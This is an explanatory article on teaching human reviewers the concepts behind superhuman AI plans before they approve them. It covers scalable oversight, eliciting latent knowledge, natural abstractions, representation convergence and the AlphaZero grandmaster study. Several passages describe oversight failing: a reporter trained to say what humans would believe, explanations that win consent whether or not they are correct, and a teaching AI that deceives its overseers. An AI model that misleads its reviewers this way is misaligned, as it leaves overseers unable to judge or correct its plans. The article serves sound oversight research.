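# Teaching people new concepts so that they can judge superhuman AI plans

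## What it means to teach a reviewer before asking for approval

Teach-then-approve oversight is a way of supervising artificial intelligence in which people learn the ideas that an AI system's proposal depends on before they accept or reject it. It addresses the problem of having to approve another party's plan without being able to foresee many of its consequences. Patients consenting to operations and city councils voting on bridges face this problem too, but they can rely on other people who understand the matter. When an AI system produces a plan that no human could have devised, there may be no person with that understanding.

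Reviewers, the people who must accept or reject a plan, already approve things they cannot assess. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Several of them ask the user to approve commands whose consequences the user cannot realistically work out in the time available. Someone who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is a little strong, since a reviewer who follows none of the reasoning can still refuse a plan because it costs too much or cannot be undone. But they cannot catch a plan whose flaws they lack the concepts to recognize.

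Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues set this beside an older definition, which is making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Teaching reviewers addresses their lack of ability, the concern of the first definition, but at least at first it takes up more of the human attention that the second treats as scarce.

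Most proposed methods largely take the judge's knowledge as given. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own answers. The evidence on such methods is mixed. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant did alone or they did unaided, though on tasks that human specialists could already do. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains of AI overseers in which each trusted system checks a stronger one. For an overall gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% in three other games, and it fell further as the overseen system grew stronger. No human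 learned anything in those games, so the figures are not direct evidence about teaching, but they are a reason to look for methods that change the overseer.

### Compressing the plan or enlarging what the reviewer knows

In an invented example, the operator of a regional power grid asks an AI system for a plan to get through the winter without blackouts. The system proposes switching out a transmission line that the engineers have always regarded as a safety margin, and changing the control settings at a dozen battery sites. The plan looks neutral or slightly worse on every measure the engineers use (voltage, frequency, spare generating capacity). The system's justification is a stability quantity, Q, which it calculates from thousands of readings across the network. Q supposedly indicates whether the grid will settle or collapse after a fault. No engineer has a word for Q. They can read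 its value off a screen, but they cannot say what it stands for or why it should outweigh voltage.

One response is to summarize the plan in terms the engineers already know, such as "the changes make the network more resilient to faults". That may be true, but it doesn't help them decide whether to approve the plan. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe the same problem with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. The statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too broad to help anyone control the program or decide whether to trust it. A complete trace of the program's arithmetic is exact but of no use to a human reader.

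When the consideration that decides a plan has no human name, whoever writes the summary has to substitute the nearest concept that has one. The engineers read "resilient", think of voltage margins, and check the plan against those. Their approval or refusal then has no connection with Q. They also don't learn the conditions attached to the plan. If a power station fails in January, they have to ask the AI again whether to put the line back, which an engineer who understood Q could work out.

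A reviewer who sees the full plan can still lack the concepts needed to judge it. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the tenth century who is handed the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. They would have no reason to expect it to cool a house until someone explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

Some people hold that existing language is enough, because any new idea can be described at greater length using old ones. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but reply that the descriptions would be cumbersome and that people could not build with them as they build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house". This argument is about convenience more than possibility, so the line between teaching and compression is less sharp than it first looks. A patient reader who works through forty pages on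 Q in ordinary English, and can then judge new cases, has been taught. Teaching differs from compression in that it leaves the reviewer able to do something they could not do before.

The definition of a concept depends on the same test. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out what is irrelevant. Someone who has the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds they have never seen. More fully, a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that lets its holder sort cases or predict outcomes they could not before. An engineer has the concept of Q when she can look at an unfamiliar state of the network and say whether it will ride out a fault. Being able to recite the formula for Q is not enough.

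An alternative to both responses is to ask the reviewer an easier question. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, proposes that people judge the decisions and contracts that changes to a program must satisfy, rather than each change, because these are short, stable and far fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points according to risk. Both ideas reduce the number of judgements, which matters a good deal if each one needs a course of lessons first, but neither removes the need for lessons. The grid operator could approve a standing rule that no change may raise the risk of collapse, but someone would still have to judge whether switching out the line breaks that rule.

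### The steps, and how each can fail

Teach-then-approve oversight has five steps in a fixed order: finding the concepts the plan rests on, putting them in a form people can learn, teaching them to the reviewer, testing the reviewer, and asking for a verdict. The middle steps have a small precedent in chess, where Schut and colleagues taught four top grandmasters from examples of AlphaZero's play and then tested them on positions they had not seen. The full sequence combines two purposes that people usually keep separate. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short research note, lists certification (approving a model's behaviour against some criterion) and pedagogy (using a model as a tutor where it outperforms humans) as separate uses for explanations of AI models. In teach-then-approve oversight, certification depends on the pedagogy that precedes it.

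People searching for a machine's concepts may settle on the wrong one because they like to find familiar things. Hewitt and colleagues recall the "sentiment neuron", a single unit inside a language model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The unit's category probably differs from the human one in systematic ways, but the label makes this easy to miss. Asking the system directly can also mislead. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, considers an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and a "reporter" that people train to answer questions about what the AI knows. If human judgement determines which answers count as right in training, a reporter that predicts what a human would believe can score as well as one that passes on what the AI knows. The two reporters give different answers only when something happens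 that humans would misread. On the grid, the first kind of reporter would explain Q in terms of voltage, and the engineers would find the explanation clear even if it was wrong.

Once a concept has been identified, it still has to be taught, and a lesson can be too hard or too easy. Hewitt and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development. This is the range of things a learner can manage with guidance but not yet alone. A lesson beyond that range is wasted, but a lesson that brings Q within range by leaving out part of it is more dangerous. For example, "Q is like spare capacity, but for timing" might serve well all summer and then mislead the reviewer on the frozen, windless evenings the plan is for.

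Reviewers may run out of time during the teaching, or the teaching may persuade them when it should have informed them. Lumbroso describes the second danger as language that takes the form of an explanation but serves to secure consent. He cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

That is why a test follows the lessons, and why it must use held-out cases, which the teacher keeps out of the lessons. Suppose the grid operator has records of sixty past disturbances. The engineers study forty of them with the AI and then predict the outcomes of the other twenty, so they can't answer from memory. The test fails if people can pass it without the concept, for instance because all twenty cases come from mild weather in which the old measures would have done just as well. It also fails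 if the examiners mark the answers against the AI's opinion instead of what the grid did. The score then measures how far the engineers agree with the AI, and if Q is a mistake, the engineers who learned the mistake best will get the highest scores.

Bodkin and colleagues propose something close to this test for companies that build AI. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without AI assistance. If they fail, development of that piece stops until they fix the problem. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain a model's internal workings, or the root causes of its behaviour, beyond what the wider industry understands. The audits therefore check that people keep up with existing human knowledge, whereas a reviewer of the grid plan would have to pass a test on something no human has known before.

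The verdict comes last, and it can be unconnected to everything before it. An engineer may pass the test on Q and then approve the plan because the AI has always been right so far. Or she may assume that understanding Q settles whether to approve the plan. It does not, because the plan may protect the cities by putting two rural districts at greater risk, and accepting that is a choice about who should bear which risks. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that even an AI agent that foresees the results of a software choice more accurately than the engineers do gains no right to make that choice for them. Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that an outsider can test. An example is "We would have refused if Q fell whenever the northern power station was offline." A reviewer who cannot state such a condition has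 probably not used the concept.

### Three reasons a plan can be beyond a reviewer

How much teaching can achieve depends on why the reviewer cannot judge the plan. Schut and colleagues name three sources of superhuman ability in AI systems: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge humans lack. They set computing power aside and group the other two as superhuman knowledge.

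Suppose the grid system had used only voltage, frequency and spare capacity, but had simulated ten million combinations of switches and settings and picked the best. The engineers would understand every concept involved but wouldn't have time to try all the combinations themselves, and teaching can't give them that time. They would need to check the plan instead, by running it through their own simulator and comparing it with a few alternatives, and accept that they can't confirm it is the best.

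Concepts that combine familiar ideas in new ways are well suited to teaching. For example, battery timing and line switching, which two departments manage separately, might cancel each other's side effects. Engineers already understand both, so the lesson should be short, although habit may make it harder to learn. Schut and colleagues report that the chess concepts they found often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of good play. They conjecture that human players decide too early which ideas are relevant to a position.

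Teaching is most needed when a plan relies on ideas that are new to the reviewer, but that is also when it is least certain to work. A good teacher could presumably have taught the tenth-century householder about pressure and temperature, but could not have taught a chimpanzee. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether some useful subjects are as far beyond humans as the air conditioner is beyond the chimpanzee. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says that any diligent reader can follow a human judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader have the same kind of mind, whereas a superintelligent system's reasoning might be impossible to follow even with full access to it. The paper treats this as the expected case, arguing that a system whose advantage comes from mental operations humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it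 had to reason in human terms.

The argument fails to distinguish reaching a conclusion from following it. Many results that took exceptional people to discover are now in school textbooks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests that something similar might be true of an AI's picture of the world, which could "click into place" for people who would have needed tens of thousands of years to develop it themselves. The report's guess is that this might take a few years. Although that is quick for a scientific revolution, it is too long to wait for a decision about this winter's grid.

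A real plan will usually draw on all three sources. An engineer who has learned Q perfectly may still have to trust that the system searched well among the plans that Q favours. Reviewers therefore need to know how much of a plan's merit the lessons cover before treating a good test result as grounds for approval.

### The hope and the doubt

The hope is that people keep real authority over decisions rather than just signing off on them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to act as teachers that keep track of what each user knows, so that humans learn the models' superhuman concepts and don't fall further behind. They see an opportunity to do this now, while models are still largely cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a more ambitious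 version, in which AI assistants speed up ordinary human science until human understanding keeps pace with that of AI.

The same report then explains why that might not happen. An AI system acquires its knowledge by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its predictions. There is no guarantee that people can acquire the same knowledge through steps they understand with similar effort. Predicting how a protein folds may take far less work than explaining why it folds that way. The report constructs this worst-case argument to defeat a proposal, and claims only that it is plausible. Bodkin and colleagues have a simpler worry, that AI will produce more output than human reviewers can handle long before any of it exceeds expert understanding.

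The other half of the doubt is whether the teacher can be trusted, since in the grid example the same system teaches the engineers about Q and proposes the plan they are about to judge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may not suit one that deceives successfully.

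## Whether an AI's concepts can be expressed in human terms

Even an honest AI could not teach people a concept that the human mind cannot hold. How likely it is that such concepts exist depends on where concepts come from. If the structure of the world mostly determines them, an AI system and a team of engineers who study the same power grid should form many of the same concepts. If they depend mostly on the mind that forms them, the engineers may have no equivalent of the AI's concept Q and no way to form one.

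### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the best-known argument that a mind's concepts depend mostly on the world it studies rather than on the kind of mind it is. The hypothesis is that very different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. It combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

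The first claim is that most of the detail in any part of the physical world makes no difference to anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict distant effects. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks something like this must often be true, or science would not work the way it does. The second claim is that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will find roughly these summaries. The third is that most human concepts, such as "tree" or "car", are such summaries.

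People may still lack some natural concepts. A tribe on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that we might be like a culture without the number zero, missing ideas that a more capable AI would find obvious. Zero is an encouraging example for teaching, since children now learn it at school.

A harder objection in the same discussion was that useful summaries may exist without being unique. Rival schools of science, for example, describe the same phenomena in different terms. The reply in defence of the hypothesis was that natural concepts are discrete, with gaps between them, which would explain how people learn a word from a few examples without ending up with a slightly different meaning each time. If that is right, an engineer who gets close to Q when being taught it will probably learn Q itself. Otherwise,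 she could settle on a similar concept that agrees with Q all summer but differs from it in January.

*Natural Abstractions*, a detailed summary and critique of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The mathematics could be sound even if real minds often didn't learn the abstractions it describes.

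### Natural latents and the translation theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most developed version of the mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations, as temperature is used to explain the motion of molecules. Given two observable parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

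*Mediation* means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either corner of the container, and someone who knows that reading can learn nothing more about the molecules in one corner by examining those in the other.

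Suppose, as a numerical example of the conditions, that a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. One observer sees only the first batch and counts 612 heads. Another sees only the second and counts 598. For a coin that is close to fair, the standard deviation of each estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, so we would expect the two estimates, 0.612 and 0.598, to be close. Redundancy therefore holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because the first batch doesn't help anyone who already knows the bias predict the second. One observer can use percentages and the other betting odds, since each can convert the other's figure. With batches of only four flips, the bias would still mediate, but the standard deviation would be 0.25 and the two estimates could easily be far apart.

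The translation theorem concerns two agents with different concepts, such as an AI system and an engineer. It assumes that they divide what they observe into the same two parts, that they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, and that each agent's latent variable mediates between the parts. Under those assumptions, the AI's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the engineer's, whichever latent she uses, if and only if the AI's latent also satisfies redundancy. When it does, anyone who knows the value of her latent can in principle work out the value of the AI's.

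In the exact case, the proof starts by fixing the value of the engineer's latent. This makes the two parts independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But redundancy means that the AI's latent can be calculated from either part alone, with the same result. It is therefore independent of itself, so it must be constant. Since this holds for each value of the engineer's latent, the AI's latent is a function of the engineer's.

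The converse holds because the engineer can use any variable that mediates, and the complete raw record of X₁ trivially does. If the AI's latent has to be a function of whatever variable she uses, it has to be a function of X₁ alone. By the same argument, it has to be a function of X₂ alone, and together these give redundancy.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, as they do in real cases. In a coin example, Wentworth and Lorell use the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. After one batch is seen, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remains about the median of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair toss. Most of that comes from coins so nearly fair that either side could come up more often. For someone who knows the bias,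 the theorem caps the uncertainty about the median at the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The theorem's assumptions limit its use for teach-then-approve oversight. An engineer who already predicted the grid as well as the AI does, and whose concepts already explained everything that links its northern and southern halves, would hardly need lessons. The theorem describes where successful teaching would end up, but doesn't guarantee that teaching will get there. It is more useful for finding human concepts inside an AI. If a human concept is natural, and the AI predicts the relevant observations as people do and fully explains how they are connected, then that concept can be recovered from the AI's latents.

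### Whether trained networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as neighbours. In their main test, the researchers used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

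*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since undermined much of this. It pointed out that some similarity scores rise by chance when networks use longer lists of numbers, and that deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To measure the effect of chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then corrected the real scores for 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a standard measure of the overall resemblance between two representations, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

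*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharing extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of connections, and the number of links that two models shared also increased with model size. They then gave less credit for a shared link when its length differed between the models. Under a rule where a 1% mismatch removed almost two thirds of the credit, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. The increase with model size also flattened out, which is more informative than the lower score because a stricter rule is bound to lower the score.

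*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging test, which used a larger collection of items. The overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's was 0.135 when the neighbours came from the original 1,024 items, but 0.008 when they came from 15 million. Pairs of models that both handled text, or both handled images, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in similar tests. If a model is given a photograph of a car, a small collection may contain only one other car, so both models pick it. In a large collection, the vision model picks a car at the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Overlap held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to about 1% of all items, which tests agreement on broad categories. The main results of Gröger and colleagues and of You and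 colleagues come from the 1,024 items, so they too may reflect broad categories more than fine ones.

Koepke and colleagues also tried longer captions, of up to 500 words, to see whether the language models had lacked information. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Captions differ from lessons, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer description will convey an unfamiliar concept.

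*Representing Beauty* (2025) cites some contrary evidence from Jha and colleagues, who translated between the representations of different models without any matched examples. That would be hard if the models shared only broad categories, though Koepke and colleagues reply that such results come from restricted settings.

Even where representations are similar, the similarity may not come from the world they represent. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and they were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity must come from their shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear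 Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that two networks represent the same thing, and calls for an analysis based on what the networks use their representations to do. That is close to the test of a concept used here, which is whether its holder can sort new cases.

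All these experiments compare machines with other machines, and the machines learned from photographs and text that people made. As a commenter on Wentworth's post observed, training a system to predict English captions pushes it to learn the concepts that English speakers use. This should make today's language models easier to explain in human terms, but there is less reason to expect the same of a system that learns from raw sensor readings or a self-taught one such as AlphaZero. Different systems probably share broad categories, but the current evidence that they share fine distinctions is weak. A plan that only an AI could devise seems more likely to depend on the fine distinctions.

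### Where the conditions fail

People may be unable to perceive some useful signals. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can change a neural network's answer. The discussion of Wentworth's post attributes this to a difference in what people and networks are inclined to learn. If some of the patterns behind such errors are also real clues, a network can be right for reasons that no person would notice. On the grid, Q might depend on a voltage flicker lasting a thousandth of a second, while the engineers' instruments show one-second averages. The theorem would not apply, because the AI and the engineers would not be observing the same things or making the same predictions. Better instruments might fix that, just as the microscope let people learn that wood is made of cells.

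Other concepts depend on detail that is spread across the whole system. One example is whether the total number of heads in the two batches of coin flips is odd or even. Someone who missed a single flip could not tell, even if they knew the bias to ten decimal places, so this quantity fails redundancy completely. Q would fail in the same way if it depended on an exact match between the timing of events in the north and in the south, so that neither half of the network revealed it. By the converse part of the theorem, an engineer could then have a complete explanation of how the two halves are related and still be unable to work out Q from it.

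Concepts also depend on what they are used for, which can make them hard to share even between people, who have similar brains and may be looking at the same things. One commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it cannot always be one, because sometimes it does not exist. The navigators were just as baffled by the anthropologists' maps.

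*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises the most general objection, that a superintelligent system's advantage may lie in mental operations humans cannot perform. The paper calls such reasoning incomprehensible and distinguishes it from opaque reasoning, which people cannot follow merely because they lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. Disclosure and better tools can fix opacity but not incomprehensibility. The paper's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept its workings hidden, claiming them as a trade secret.

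Following an argument is usually, but not always, easier than finding it. Suppose the winter plan is good because of fifty thousand weak signals, each of which matters slightly and only in combination with the others, and no shorter summary preserves the answer. Checking the conclusion would then take the same reasoning as reaching it, and the AI would have no intermediate idea to teach. The hypothesis's claim that short summaries are enough would be false in this case, and a better teacher could not fix that.

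The defence of Wentworth's hypothesis contains a partial answer. Some summaries, such as the typical DNA sequence of a kind of tree, are too large for a human brain, but people can still refer to them, reason about their properties and work out how to estimate them. Engineers might similarly learn which faults raise Q and which do not affect it. That would help them question the plan, but they would not fully have the concept, because they could not judge an unfamiliar state of the network for themselves.

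It is not clear how many of an AI's useful plans would be incomprehensible to people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* shows that such plans are possible, but it gives no way to estimate how common they would be. A system could also be far ahead of people through computing power alone, and people could then check many of its results.

### A translatable concept may still be unlearnable

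When all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a function exists, but it sets no limit on how complicated the function is. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has the number already has the factors. But if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The proof even allows the engineer's "concept" to be the raw record of half the grid. If Q is natural, it is a function of that record, but giving her the record would teach her nothing.

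People can also learn concepts that are not natural. The offside rule in football is a human convention that an alien studying physics would not arrive at, but a newcomer can learn to apply it in an afternoon. So proving whether Q is natural would not settle whether the engineers can learn it by winter. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even where translation is possible in principle, the two sides still have to work out which words refer to which latents. This could take the engineers ten minutes or ten years, and the theorem sets no limit on the time.

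## Extracting a concept from a superhuman system and teaching it to experts

Theory does not predict how long a particular concept takes to learn, but an experiment can measure it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, preprint 2023, published in PNAS in 2025) reports such an experiment with AlphaZero and four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The experiment covers every step of teach-then-approve oversight except the final approval.

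McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had earlier searched AlphaZero for human chess concepts and found many strong matches, although the program had never seen a human game. That kind of search can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network and found that its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Schut and colleagues searched the deeper layers of AlphaZero for other concepts.

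### Finding a concept nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can have more or less of it. They accept that this will miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated way.

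To find a direction without knowing what it stands for, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it considered and rejected. If there was a reason for the choice, something should be more present along the chosen line. They look for the simplest vector v that fits:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here v gives a weight to each activation in one layer. The activations after t moves are z⁺ₜ on the chosen line and z⁻ₜ on the rejected one, and both lines run for T moves. The product v · z measures how much of the concept a position has. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Minimising it pushes most of them to zero, which reflects the idea that a concept leaves out what is irrelevant. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

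Suppose a layer had just two numbers, (5, 2) on the chosen line and (3, 2) on the rejected one. The second number is the same on both lines, so its weight goes to zero and the concept depends only on the first. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version must require some gap between the two sides. When a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which makes v less likely to fit by accident or mix several ideas.

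They chose which layers to search by feeding the network 17,184 positions and counting the independent directions that the activations spanned. In layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. This difference is only a rough sign that AlphaZero's play contains something that grandmasters' play lacks. To focus on ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

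### Two filters

The search produces many vectors, and some describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. The first filter keeps those that another network can learn. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line shows more of the concept than a rejected line does. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions. It trains on some of the prototypes by minimising

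loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where x runs over the training positions and π(x) is the set of probabilities that a network gives to the possible moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ. The student's score is then the share of held-out prototypes on which its favourite move is the same as the teacher's.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check whether any lesson from a stronger player would help as much. Those students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training through self-play. Requiring that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. Passing this filter is some evidence that a concept is useful, but little evidence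 that people can learn it, because a student with the same design as its teacher is about as easy to teach as a student can be.

The second filter is for novelty. It asks whether the concept is easier to rebuild from the activations that AlphaZero's games produce than from those that human games produce:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The vectors uᵢʰ are the main directions in the activations from human games, and uᵢᵃ are those from AlphaZero's. The numbers βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that rebuild v most closely. Each term is the error that remains, so the score is positive when the directions from human games rebuild v less accurately. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters. However, this filter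 uses only games people have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that has never come up in one of them.

### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they solved puzzles unaided. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Phases 1 and 3 took two hours each and phase 2 took one hour, according to the preprint, and the players did all of it at home. Schut and colleagues marked a right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. They report 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but phase 2 repeated the puzzles from phase 1, so each player saw only 24 to 32 different positions.

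The preprint reports the scores as percentages, which fit 12 or 16 puzzles a phase. The journal version prints the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

Added together, that is 13 of 52 before the lessons and 24 of 51 after them, or 25% rising to 47%. (The 44% for the fourth player fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15, so one puzzle seems to have dropped out between the two versions.)

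One concept that a player did learn, improving from none of four puzzles to two of four, involves a quiet move by White that prepares an unconventional sacrifice. In the first example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and have the better position. In the second example, a modest queen move prepares the advance of a pawn that shelters White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what makes these two plans a single concept, so it is hard to say whether the player learned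 the concept that the vector represents or something that merely overlaps with it.

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The researchers suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts were harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers. With only four puzzles per concept, one unlucky position can turn an improvement into no change, so we can't tell from these results which concepts grandmasters are unable to learn.

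Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small for the counts. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be under three standard errors instead of seven. That is still respectable, but the 13 concepts are spread over only four people.

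The players also got different puzzles before and after the teaching. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but one set of four could still have been harder than the other. They did not test the players again weeks later, so the study cannot show whether the learning lasted.

The journal version adds no comparison group of players. It acknowledges that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, but argues that players of this class look for unobvious ideas anyway. That is fair up to a point, though someone who has just watched a dozen natural moves turn out to be wrong has good reason to distrust the next one. The researchers could have checked by giving some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the student networks. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and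 a proof of concept. It shows that a few hours with examples can bring very strong players closer to AlphaZero's choices, but not how much of that was due to the concepts.

### How professional Go players changed

Go offers a much larger sample, although nobody designed the lessons. Players take turns placing stones, and try to enclose territory and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became public in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman program whose code is public. If KataGo gave its own preferred move a 55% chance of winning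 and the professional's move 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. *Computers and chess masters* cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that the gain was about two percentage points within two years, and that younger players improved more. It also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the change.

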